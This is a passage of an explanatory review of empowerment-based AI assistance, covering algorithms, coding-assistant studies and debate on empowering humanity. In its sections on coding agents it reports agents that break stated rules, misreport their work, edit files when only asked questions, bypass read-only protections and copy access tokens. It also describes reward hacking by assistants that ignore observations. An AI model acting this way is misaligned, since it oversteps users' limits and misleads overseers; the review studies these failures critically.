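Here π_H and π_R are the policies of the human and the robot, and a_t^H is the human's action at time t. The future state s⁺ is a random number of steps ahead. γ, which is between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead s⁺ tends to be and how much later moments count in the sum. When γ is 0.9, s⁺ is about ten steps ahead on average.

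Suppose a person has four working buttons but uses only the ones for rooms A and B, equally often. For a single press, their empowerment is 2 bits and their effective empowerment is 1 bit. If the buttons for C and D break, empowerment falls to 1 bit while effective empowerment stays the same. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment therefore spends no effort on options the person doesn't use, even those they may want next year.

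An example in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) blurs the difference between ordinary and effective empowerment. Two agents are locked in separate rooms, and the one with a key is said to have higher effective empowerment even if it does not choose to leave. That is true of ordinary empowerment, but under Myers and colleagues' formula, a key adds nothing to effective empowerment if its holder never uses it.

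Effective empowerment also depends on variation in what people do. Someone who presses the button for room A every time has an effective empowerment of 0, even though the button works. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make a related point that if people pursue their goals without randomness, their actions add no information about the outcome once you know the goal, so all the information comes from differences between goals. An assistant can still measure how much control such people have if it observes different people, or the same person on different days, pursuing different goals. But it will undervalue things that someone always uses in the same way, such as a kettle they use at seven every morning.

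### How ESR learns to help

To compute effective empowerment directly, an assistant would need the probability of every future state, which is impractical in a complicated environment. Myers and colleagues get round this with an algorithm called Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR. It learns three representations, each of which turns a situation into a list of numbers:

- φ(s, a^R, a^H) represents the current state together with the robot's and the human's actions.
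- φ′(s, a^R) represents the state and the robot's action but leaves out the human's.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a later state.

The algorithm trains them by making them match moments with what came later. It takes N moments from recorded play, each paired with a state from later in the same recording. It compares two lists by their inner product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For moment i, training increases

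log [ exp(φ_i · ψ_i) / Σ_j exp(φ_i · ψ_j) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking the true later state out of the N candidates. If the inner product is 2 for the true state and 0 for each of three others, the probability is 71%. Training also includes the reverse task, picking the moment that belongs to a given later state, and repeats both tasks with φ′ in place of φ. Researchers call this a contrastive loss because the algorithm learns by comparing true pairs with false ones.

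After enough training, φ · ψ is, apart from a constant, the logarithm of how much more likely the later state is than usual, given the state and both actions. φ′ · ψ is the same without knowledge of the human's action. The difference between them gives the robot its reward:

r = (φ(s, a^R, a^H) − φ′(s, a^R)) · ψ(s⁺)

Consider a person who is equally likely to press any of four buttons, each of which opens a different room. The room that opens has a probability of 1 given the button the person pressed, but 1/4 without that information. It is therefore four times as likely given the press, and the reward is log2 4 = 2 bits. If the buttons open rooms at random, knowing which one the person pressed doesn't change the probability, so the reward is log2 1 = 0. The average reward is the mutual information in Myers and colleagues' formula, apart from a constant that does not affect which policy is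 best.

The robot repeats three steps. It acts alongside the person and stores what happens, improves its representations, and uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns more of this reward. It must plan ahead, because clearing a path may take several moves before the person benefits. When Myers and colleagues had it optimize only the next reward, it did much worse.

ESR doesn't need a list of goals or a simulator, but it must observe every action the person takes, which Myers and colleagues consider one of its main limitations. It also learns by trial and error, so someone has to work with the robot while it is still bad at helping.

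### A link between empowerment and reward

An assistant could raise someone's effective empowerment without helping them get what they want. Myers and colleagues prove that the two are connected under certain assumptions:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is effective empowerment, with natural logarithms in place of base 2. J is the average reward the person obtains over all the goals they might have, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The person follows the Boltzmann model with a given β, and e is about 2.718. Rearranged, the formula sets a floor under the person's reward:

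J ≥ (e/β) × √E

If β is 10, an effective empowerment of 1 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27, and 2 guarantees at least 0.38. These are only minimums, so an assistant that doubled effective empowerment from 1 to 2 could still lower the actual average reward from, say, 0.6 to 0.5. The theorem also doesn't compare the person's reward with what they would get without help. For a given effective empowerment, this minimum falls as β grows, so the guarantee is weakest for people who are best at choosing what they want.

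The theorem assumes that people's rewards are spread evenly over all possible states. A room with ten lamps, each on or off, has 1,024 states. Someone who wants to read cares about only one lamp, but under the assumption they are equally likely to want any of the 1,024 patterns. Real goals are far more concentrated. Myers and colleagues note that the argument can work for other distributions with a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. To make the correction, a designer would need some of the knowledge about goals that the method was supposed to do without.

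Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an assistant that can either let a person reach any of four goals or give them control of seven switches unrelated to those goals. The switches give the person more empowerment, so an assistant that maximizes it leaves every goal out of reach. They apply the same criticism to Myers and colleagues' method, but it is weaker there because a person who ignores the switches has no effective empowerment over them. An assistant using that measure would have reason to make the goals reachable instead.

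The theorem also assumes that the person can eventually reach every state. This holds automatically in an experiment that keeps resetting to a random starting state, but it fails in the kitchen once the helper has poured the only carton of cream. The theorem therefore does not cover irreversible mistakes.

Finally, the theorem applies only when γ is close enough to 1, which means a very long horizon. Over such a horizon, a single action has almost no direct effect on where things end up. The proof relies instead on what the action reveals about the person's goal, and so about where they will spend their time. If everyone had the same goal, an action would not reveal even that. Myers and colleagues do not say how close to 1 γ must be. Their standard setting in the grid was 0.9, so the theorem gives a reason to try the method but may not apply to their experiments.

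### Harder grids and simulated kitchens

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on Du and colleagues' grid. With two blocks, ESR learned more slowly than the older empowerment method but eventually performed about as well. With more blocks, up to ten, ESR earned significantly more reward, and the older method did worse than a helper that moved at random. Goal inference also failed on all but the easiest version. A 5 × 5 grid allows 300 arrangements of two identical blocks and about 3.3 million arrangements of ten, and Myers and colleagues argue that sampling random futures does not scale to problems of that size.

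They then used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. One cook was a program trained to imitate human play and the other was the assistant. These are the scores for three kitchen layouts:

| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
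| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The "reward inference" assistant estimates the cook's goal from the cook's behaviour. ESR scored highest in every layout, 21% to 40% above the random helper.

The most striking results are from the cramped room, where the random helper scored more than 13 times as much as the older empowerment method. Myers and colleagues write that the older method did no better than a random helper, which understates this gap. Reward inference also scored well below the random helper. Both assistants may have got in the cook's way because the kitchen is small, but the researchers do not report what went wrong. They also give no score for the cook working alone or beside a partner that stood still, so the table shows that ESR was the best of these helpers but not how much any of them helped or interfered.

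In one recorded game in the ring-shaped kitchen, the ESR assistant waited for the other cook to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, even though a different pot was already nearly full. Myers and colleagues explain that the assistant was following the cook's lead because that gave the cook's action more effect. An assistant designed only for speed might have filled the other pot. Following the cook's lead is probably better for someone who wants to stay in charge of the cooking, but the game's score doesn't measure that benefit.

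### Tests with people

Imitating recordings of human play does not make a program react as a person would, for instance by getting annoyed or changing tactics when a helper blocks the stove. Myers and colleagues list the lack of tests with real people as a limitation. Du and colleagues had 20 people fly their lander, which *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* overlooks when it describes earlier work on help without goal inference as limited to simulated users. The copilot in that study used the variance shortcut along with a reward for landing, so the results are better evidence for a stability bonus than for empowerment in the strict sense.

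Later, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) tuned a coding assistant to increase a programmer's empowerment, using existing text instead of trial and error with a person. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time (p = 0.015). This is better evidence that people like this kind of help than simulated cooks can provide. However, neither study tested ESR itself, and rejecting a code suggestion with a keystroke is much easier than getting a robot to move away from the stove.

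## Language-model assistants that do more than the person wanted

A coding assistant uses a language model to continue a half-written program. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, and nothing in this process indicates where the programmer would like it to stop. Programmers can accept or reject a suggestion with one keystroke, so they can easily accept more than they have read. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes a common result in which the suggestion starts out helpful, the programmer accepts a large block, and then they have to spend time fixing the one part that is wrong.

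Suppose a programmer types the first line of a function that removes duplicates from a guest list. The assistant writes the rest, a loop that keeps each name the first time it appears. It has to decide whether "Ann Lee" and "ann lee" are the same guest, and it treats them as different. The programmer would have wanted to make that choice, but the finished code doesn't show that there was one. They find out when a guest gets two invitations, and then have to work out which line caused it. If the assistant had stopped just before the comparison, the programmer would have had one line to write.

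### A wrong guess or unwanted work

If the programmer wanted to count the duplicates rather than remove them, the assistant has inferred the wrong goal. A question from the assistant or a clearer function name could have prevented the mistake. But suppose the programmer is a student who does want to remove the duplicates, and also wants to practise writing loops. The assistant has guessed correctly what the function is for and written it without errors, but the student has lost the chance to practise.

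In the example of the two "Ann Lee"s, the assistant was right about the function's purpose but got a detail wrong because it kept writing after its evidence ran out. An assistant that stopped at that point would avoid this kind of mistake without needing to know the answer.

### Stopping where the text becomes hard to predict

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* tries to teach assistants to stop in such places, with a method called Empower. Its training examples come from finished programs:

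1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate how probable each of the following tokens was, given everything before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time, and keep the longest continuation whose product stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation when it sees the text before the cut.

The threshold is 2^−η, where η is a number that the designer chooses. With η at 0.32 the threshold is 0.80, and with η at 4 it is 0.0625. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3:

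| Token | Probability | Product so far | Kept at η = 0.32? | Kept at η = 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.86 | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.77 | No | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 0.23 | No | Yes |

The fourth token looks most like a decision, but neither setting stops exactly there. At 0.32, the continuation ends one token early, although the third token was as predictable as the second. The rule limits total uncertainty rather than detecting a sudden drop in predictability, so it also cuts off long stretches of routine code. If every token had a probability of 99%, this setting would keep only 22 tokens. At 4, the continuation includes the uncertain fourth token and goes on. In otherwise certain text, this setting would allow three choices between two equally likely options and stop at the fourth.

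The probabilities come from the assistant itself before this training. It is given the program but not the problem the program has to solve, so choices that depend on the goal tend to look uncertain, as the method requires. A model that was also given the problem might predict those choices confidently, and the assistant would then learn to make them for people whose problem it has not been given.

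Because the training needs only text, nobody has to rate the assistant's suggestions.

### From predictability to control

The paper connects this rule to effective empowerment, the control that people have through the way they actually behave. The person's action is now the next token they write:

E = H(next token | text so far) − H(next token | later text, text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

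H is entropy, as before. If the person's next token is almost certain, the right-hand side is close to zero, so writing that token gives them almost no control over what follows, and the assistant can write it for them.

The method makes several approximations to get from this formula to the stopping rule. It uses a language model's probabilities in place of the person's. It also replaces the entropy, an average over everything the person might write, with −log2 of the probability of the one token in the program. Suppose nine programmers in ten would treat the two "Ann Lee"s as different. The entropy of that choice is 0.47 bits, but a program that treats them as different scores only 0.15 bits, and one that treats them as the same scores 3.32. Over many programs the scores average to the entropy, but most of the training examples will train the assistant to keep writing past this decision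 instead of stopping.

More fundamentally, the measure does not distinguish important choices from trivial ones. The paper sets γ, which controls how far ahead effective empowerment looks, to 0. If the later text is then the program just after the person's next token, it contains that token, so the second entropy in the formula is zero and "control" means only unpredictability. Whether to call a variable "total" or "result" counts as much as an equally uncertain choice between two algorithms. The rule also does not measure what the person can do after accepting a suggestion. It assumes that people gain control by reaching the next uncertain point sooner.

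### Simulated programmers

The researchers first tested Empower on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of competition programming problems. A language model, Gemma-3-27B, played the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. The same model had written the training programs by attempting each of 4,138 problems once, so neither training nor testing used human text.

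These are the results for one of the three assistants, Llama-3.1-8B, with η at 0.32:

| Version of the assistant | Problems solved | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% | 67.0% |
| No extra training | 6.4% | 38.3% |
| No extra training, ten-token limit | 6.4% | 64.9% |
| Trained to write the next 10 tokens | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Trained to write the next 20 tokens | 7.0% | 23.1% |

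Limiting the untrained assistant to ten tokens raised its acceptance rate almost to Empower's but did not increase the number of problems solved. When a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, played the programmer, it accepted 53.7% of the ten-token assistant's suggestions and solved 15.6% of the problems. With Empower, it accepted 31.7% of the suggestions but solved 28.2% of the problems. People who judge assistants by acceptance rate could therefore pick the worse one.

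According to the paper's summary, Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant trained on ordinary continuations. Compared with the 20-token version, however, Empower achieved a gain of about that size in only one of the six pairings of assistant and simulated programmer, and gains of 31% to 151% in the other five. Empower still solved the most problems in all six. But the researchers give no score for the simulated programmers working alone, so the tests cannot show whether Empower helped them or only interfered less than the other assistants.

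### Eighteen programmers

The user study compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained with Empower and one without that training whose output was limited to 20 tokens. Neither the 18 participants nor the researchers watching them knew which version was which. Each participant worked on one of two small Python problems, such as simulating a player who walks around a grid with lava in it, for up to 25 minutes without help and then for up to 15 minutes with each assistant.

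The 78% who preferred Empower were 14 of the 18 participants, asked which assistant they would enjoy using more. The p-value of 0.015 counts only results in Empower's favour, and counting both directions would double it to about 0.03. Only 61% thought its suggestions were more relevant, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The editor recorded these averages:

| | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
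|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The difference in acceptance rate was statistically significant (p = 0.0002), but participants still turned down more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. They accepted fewer suggestions in total from Empower, about 17 per person compared with 21. The assistants differed most in how much they wrote. Empower showed each person about 9,000 characters, and the other assistant showed about 27,000.

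Participants also deleted less text after accepting Empower's suggestions, and 17 of the 18 said so when asked. They deleted less mostly because Empower's suggestions were only about half as long as the other assistant's. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted a larger share of Empower's text, about 22% compared with 16% for the other assistant.

The paper calls the other assistant a strong baseline. People in a pilot study had tended to prefer this version, but it was still a small model with an arbitrary limit. A better test would compare Empower with an assistant whose suggestions were just as short and infrequent but stopped at random. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether people liked Empower because it stopped in the right places or because it interrupted them less.

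The researchers also set η to 4 for the participants, again after the pilot, whereas the simulations used 0.32. The participants therefore preferred an assistant whose training examples could continue past a few real choices. Each participant solved the same problem three times, so they had already made most of their decisions by the time the assistants appeared. This design suits a test of whether an assistant gets in the way of people who know what they want to write, but it is less informative about people who are still deciding.

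### Predictable text can be unwanted

One limitation the researchers acknowledge is that all their problems came from programming competitions or resembled those that did. Such problems state exactly what the program has to do, which leaves little room to misread the person's intent. In ordinary work, programmers often decide what they want while they are writing the code.

Predictability also depends on what most people do. If a programmer deliberately leaves out an error check, which is unusual, the predictable continuation includes it. The student's loop is extremely predictable, so Empower would train an assistant to write all of it. The method works well for people who find routine code a chore, which probably describes most professional programmers most of the time.

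The models in these experiments had 8 or 14 billion parameters and completed a few words at a time. Many programmers now use agents, which take a request in plain language, edit files and run commands, and report back after many steps. The paper suggests that Empower could extend to agents by letting them take an action whenever the person would predictably have taken it. But the person sees an agent's extra work only after the agent has done it.

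### Agents that exceed the request

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, from September 2024 to April 2026. They used a language model to find every episode in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, which gave 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. An episode could belong to more than one category:

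| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Went beyond the request on its own initiative | 10.2% |

These categories nearly separate wrong guesses about what the developer wanted from unwanted work. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left an important gap in the request. For example, one developer asked for pagination and got a page that scrolled forever instead of numbered pages. Agents that went beyond the request usually either changed code when the developer had only asked a question or added new infrastructure for a small task. About 39% of these cases also involved a misreading. In about 6% of all episodes, or roughly 1,000, the agent did too much and the researchers recorded no misreading.

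Some of the stated rules were attempts to prevent over-assistance. One developer asked for a minimal database change to allow one column to be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration.

In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to undo, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to undo, for instance when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Episodes became less frequent over the period. The share in which agents went beyond the request also fell, but the share in which they broke rules rose. Agents, users and tasks all changed in that time, so the figures do not show why these rates changed.

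The study depends on developers saying that something is wrong. If a developer quietly deletes the extra code, or keeps it because removing it is too much trouble, the logs contain nothing to count. The logs also cannot show that someone would have liked to do the work themselves.

### Questions treated as instructions

AI companies have found similar behaviour by monitoring the agents their own staff use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cites a case from OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another computer to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. Outsiders cannot see these internal sessions, so Lim and Neo instead took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a language model continue in the user's place for up to three exchanges with the agent.

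In one test, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." These counts include edits to comments and documentation. A person who rechecked ten sessions did not think such edits went too far. By that standard, only about 55% of the flagged cases would count, though ten sessions are too few for a precise figure.

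This test exposes a weakness in the idea of extending Empower to agents. Many people who ask whether a change is feasible will go on to ask for it, so the change may well be a predictable next step. But the person asked because they had not decided yet. An agent that makes the change at once acts on a prediction of their decision instead of letting them make it.

Stating clear limits often helps keep agents from doing more than they were asked. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and checked whether they did anything outside the task, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never did so when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but did in 17.1% of cases when the researchers removed that statement. Lim and Neo found something similar when a task required a change to a read-only file. Without a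 written rule, the three agents bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. With a rule against it, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Terra never bypassed it, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions.

These results seem to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that broken rules were the most common complaint, perhaps partly because people are more likely to object when they have already said what they want. A developer may also state a dozen rules over several hours in a real session, whereas the tests gave the agent one rule just before it mattered. Stating limits takes little effort and is worth doing, but it only covers the extra work that the person thought of in advance.

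### Choosing when to offer help

Some assistants offer help before anyone asks. They risk interrupting a person who is thinking, so their designers look for signs of a good moment to step in. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes a prototype that offers help after a programmer has been inactive for 30 seconds, finished a block of code, run the program or pasted several lines. If the programmer ignores an offer made during a pause, the prototype waits 30 seconds longer the next time. It uses the programmer's silence as evidence, which the assistant in the grid of blocks failed to do.

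Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested the timing of an assistant's suggestions with 15 professional developers over five days of their normal work. The assistant suggested code improvements after a developer gave it an unclear instruction, rejected one of its edits, or committed their changes (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). It first showed a small notice and changed nothing unless the developer agreed.

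Developers took up 52% of the offers that came after a commit but dismissed 62% of those that came after a rejected edit. One developer in an earlier round of interviews explained the preference for later help: "I separate writing code and optimizing it." A rejection may mean that the person wants a better edit or that they would rather do it themselves, and the assistant responded to both with another offer.

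Developers also spent less time interpreting these suggestions than interpreting help they had requested (45 seconds compared with 101), but the requested help may have concerned harder problems. Taking up an offer shows only that the developer was willing to look at it. Kuo and colleagues' percentages compare offers made at different moments and do not show whether the developers would have written better code, or been happier, without any offers.

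### Misunderstandings in ordinary conversations

Outside programming, people mostly use language models through chat, where the assistant acts by writing. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, the researchers had a language model label the conversations and saw only grouped results.

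Something slowed the user down in 49.7% of the conversations. In 42% of those, or about one conversation in five overall, the user had left something out and Claude had then misinterpreted the request. Users tried to fix the problem in most cases, usually by correcting the misunderstanding or supplying what was missing, and the trouble often led to a clearer request. A misunderstanding in a chat does far less harm than one that has already changed a file.

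Shao and colleagues also judged that the person led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations. The AI did most or all of the work in 18%, rising to 59% when the task was to make a presentation. These figures don't measure how much of the work people wanted the AI to do, and someone who hands over a whole presentation may be glad to. The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers tested each set of labelling instructions on only ten conversations, revised them until all ten were labelled correctly, and could not check the labels on the Claude conversations. The sample also excludes Claude Code and Anthropic's other agents, where unrequested actions matter most.

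### When people approve of too much help

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a more serious effect in 1.5 million Claude conversations. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person holds false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. This differs from a fall in effective empowerment, because someone who acts on a false belief may still have a lot of control over what happens.

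Some of the examples are straightforward over-assistance. Users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude supplied complete messages with emojis and instructions such as how many hours to wait before replying. Many users seem to have sent these messages word for word. Claude had understood the goal, and the users had asked for the help. But a romantic message matters partly because of who wrote it, and some users later regretted sending theirs, saying things like "it wasn't me."

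Even the most common kind of serious case, a conversation with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average.

Developers commonly train assistants on approval. They collect people's judgments of different answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its predictions to reward the assistant. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer an assistant that writes the whole message, and 40 prefer one that helps them improve their own draft. The second model will score the complete message higher. If nothing in the requests distinguishes the two groups, an assistant trained hard enough on that score will write complete messages for all 100.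 Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for disempowerment. Modern training also uses other signals, such as written principles, so approval is not the only influence on how an assistant behaves.

The ratings do not show that people like being disempowered. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did afterwards. They also did not show the same user a more restrained answer for comparison. People in distress may be more grateful for any reply, and the few users who give ratings may differ from the rest. Some people may also want to defer to the assistant, and may be right to. The study excludes the loss of skills that people do not need to judge and act well,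 so a student who never learned to write the loop would not normally count as disempowered.

Users can also give higher ratings to an assistant that does less, as they did in the Empower study. Whether they do may depend on how soon they notice the harm from too much help. A programmer who accepts the wrong code usually finds out within minutes, before anyone asks for a rating. Someone who sends an apology the assistant wrote may not regret it for weeks, if ever, and by then their positive rating is already in the training data. Developers could ask some users for another rating a month later, although many would not answer and those who did might not remember the conversation well.

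## When keeping options open works against the person

An assistant trained on people's ratings may do too much because people like the extra help at the time. An assistant that maximizes empowerment avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on approval. But it counts every loss of options as a loss to the person, even though people often give up options to get what they want.

### Goals that use up options

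Du and colleagues accept that maximizing empowerment will sometimes be the wrong way to help, and they gave the paper's reviewers the example of a goal inside a tunnel. Someone in a tunnel can only go forwards or back, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment may try to keep them out even if what they want is inside.

Myers and colleagues call this perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment, and give a more serious example. A couple with a child have far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that makes it harder for people to have children. If the couple could choose between 16 places before having the child and 4 afterwards, their empowerment over holidays would fall from 4 bits to 2. A couple who want a child would presumably still want one even if a broader count, including everything that only parents can do, also came out lower.

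The hovering copilot in the lander study shows how this can turn into interference. Suppose that landing ends the game and pays the copilot 100 points, while every step in the air pays a bonus of b for the pilot's empowerment. The copilot multiplies rewards by 0.99 for each step it has to wait. Hovering forever is then worth

b + 0.99b + 0.99²b + … = b / (1 − 0.99) = 100b

so it beats landing at once if b is greater than 1. Hovering for one step and then landing is worth b + 99, which also beats 100 if b is greater than 1. The copilot therefore never reaches a moment when it would rather land. With a discount of 0.999 instead of 0.99, a bonus of just over 0.1 is enough, so a copilot that cares more about the future needs less encouragement to hover.

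A smaller bonus for keeping options open stops the copilot from hovering, but the right size is hard to find when people's goals differ. The designer could instead compare the person's options with those they would have had without the assistant. A pilot who lands alone also gives up options, so landing would no longer count against the copilot. But the designer then has to predict what the pilot would have done alone, which is difficult when both are flying the same craft.

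### Noise that looks like control

Even when more control would help, the assistant may measure it wrongly. Du and colleagues' variance shortcut counts gusts of wind as control. Suppose a pilot is equally likely to press left or right. In calm air, a command moves the craft 2 metres, with a little random drift. In a storm, it moves the craft only 1 metre and gusts throw the craft about, so the shortcut can rate the pilot as having more control in the storm than in calm air.

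| | Total variance | Variance due to noise | Difference | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 4.25 | 0.25 | 4 | almost 1 |
| Storm | 26 | 25 | 1 | 0.03 |

A copilot that maximized total variance would head for the storm, where the pilot has almost no control. Subtracting the variance due to noise ranks the two places correctly. To estimate that variance, though, the copilot has to simulate each sequence of commands several times. If it repeats each of ten sequences ten times, it needs 100 simulated flights for every state instead of ten, which is a lot of extra computation for a copilot that learns while someone is playing.

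### Looking too far ahead or not far enough

The designer also has to decide how far ahead the assistant looks. Suppose someone stands at a junction where boxes block both ways, and the assistant can clear only one. On the left, four rooms lie within two steps. On the right, 100 places lie just beyond a bridge that takes five steps to cross. An assistant that looks three steps ahead will clear the left, because the places beyond the bridge are too far away for it to count. Franzmeyer and colleagues' short-sighted helpers made a similar mistake when they blocked a dead end with an apple in it.

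Looking six steps ahead would include the other side of the bridge, but it takes far more computation. With a very long horizon, the number of places the person can reach also doesn't reflect delays. If the person can reach every place within 1,000 steps whether or not the assistant moves the boxes, moving them doesn't change the count. An assistant that maximized only that count would have no reason to clear a path, or to leave a doorway before it had to. Discounting later states, as Myers and colleagues do, makes delays matter, but it also reduces the weight of whatever lies beyond the bridge.

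### Controls that nobody can use

Suppose four keys steer a wheelchair in four directions, and its user presses each equally often. Each press carries 2 bits of information about where the chair goes. If an assistant rearranges the keys so that none keeps its old direction, each press still carries 2 bits, but a user who presses the usual key for left will never go left. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit this observation to Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, who made it in 2022 about devices that learn what their users' commands mean.

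People can get used to a new layout if it stays the same. But the formula for empowerment takes the current state as given, so the layout could be different in every part of the room and still score 2 bits everywhere. Few people could learn to steer such a chair. The assistant would be indifferent between this shuffled layout and a consistent one, and it would choose the shuffled one if it came with a fifth working key, because that would raise the score to 2.32 bits.

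Reddy, Levine and Dragan's remedy is to also reward mutual information between the situation and the user's command. If four equally common situations each call for a different key, someone who knows the layout supplies 2 bits of this information, and someone who presses keys at random supplies none. The remedy works only if confused users become erratic, because a user who confidently and consistently presses a different wrong key for each situation scores as well as one who presses the right keys.

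### People who always do the same thing

Someone who presses the same button every time has no effective empowerment, and a short derivation shows that no assistant can change this. The information that an action a carries about a later state s⁺, given the current state s, is

I(a; s⁺ | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s⁺, s) ≤ H(a | s)

The inequality holds because entropy cannot be negative. If someone always does the same thing in a given state, H(a | s) is 0. Mutual information cannot be negative either, so it must also be 0. This is true at every step, so the total is 0 whatever the assistant does, whether it clears the person's path or stands still.

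Small departures from routine hardly change this. Someone who takes one action 99% of the time and another 1% has an entropy of 0.08 bits, compared with 2 bits for someone who chooses at random among four actions. The assistant can get more reward only by creating situations where the person's behaviour varies, and an unexpected obstacle might make it vary more than a clear path would.

The problem is smaller for people whose goals vary from day to day. If someone goes to the study on half of mornings and to the kitchen on the others, the assistant can score up to 1 bit by keeping both rooms accessible. But if the assistant can also see a calendar that shows which mornings are for work, the person becomes completely predictable, and the score falls to 0 although they have lost nothing.

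### Assistants that look away

The assistant could get that bit back by ignoring the calendar. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict what it observes might do something like this. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend.

An assistant can even mistake correlation for control. Suppose someone carries an umbrella whenever the forecast predicts rain, the forecast is always right, and it rains on half of all days. If the assistant hasn't seen the forecast, the umbrella gives it 1 bit of information about whether the street will be wet, so the person seems to control whether the street gets wet. Once the assistant reads the forecast, the umbrella gives it no new information about the street.

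Measures based on what an agent will see, rather than on the future state of the world, have a similar flaw. Jacob Cannell's LessWrong post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) gives the example of a mirror, which makes an agent's actions highly visible to it without giving it any more power. Measuring effects on the world removes the assistant's incentive to hand out mirrors. A designer can also calculate the score from sensors that the assistant cannot cover or switch off, but no set of sensors will record everything that explains what people do.

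### The debate about empowering humanity

Cannell's post is mainly about AI systems more capable than people. He proposes empowerment as their aim and argues that a safe AI would not need a detailed model of human values: "It simply needs to empower us."

He starts from the fact that health, knowledge, wealth and influence are useful for almost anything a person might want later. He argues that the further ahead people plan, the more the best plan for their own goals resembles the best plan for gaining power, whatever those goals are. A detailed model of people's values becomes less accurate as they change, while empowerment allows for change. And any AI clever enough to seek power for itself would already have to understand agents and their prospects, so its designers would only need to change whose power it seeks.

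Not everyone accepts the premise that most goals lead to power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad argues that there are five challenges to the leading theorems meant to show that artificial agents are likely to seek power. Most replies to Cannell, however, accept the premise and object to what he concludes from it.

Charlie Steiner objects that people want power in order to use it, and using it often leaves them with less. An AI that aimed only to make him powerful would oppose his spending anything, and would favor turning him into someone who wanted nothing but power. Suppose a person's savings grow by 5% a year. Waiting another year will always give them more options, so the AI always advises them to wait. Someone saving for a house would also wait for a while, but would then buy the house, which a person who kept following the AI's advice would never do.

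Cannell replied that such conflicts come only from short-term wants, which an AI could learn separately while using empowerment for the long term. He denied that the AI would need to change anyone's long-term goals, arguing that a very capable AI could make people richer more easily than it could make them greedier.

Another commenter cited the hovering copilot as evidence that empowerment is not safe to maximize. Cannell answered that the researchers had merely set the weight too high, and that the game was too short to be a fair test. He wrote that if the game had limited fuel and years of life after landing, the best plan for empowerment would be to land safely.

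The numbers from the hovering example partly support him. If a landed pilot keeps earning a bonus of c for every step from touchdown onwards, landing is worth 100 + 100c, and hovering wins only if b exceeds c by more than 1. The game makes the problem look worse than it is because the pilot's options vanish when the game ends. A fuel limit helps less, because when b exceeds c by more than 1, the copilot still gains by hovering until the tank is almost empty and landing only then. Some choices, like having a child, may also reduce a person's options for decades.

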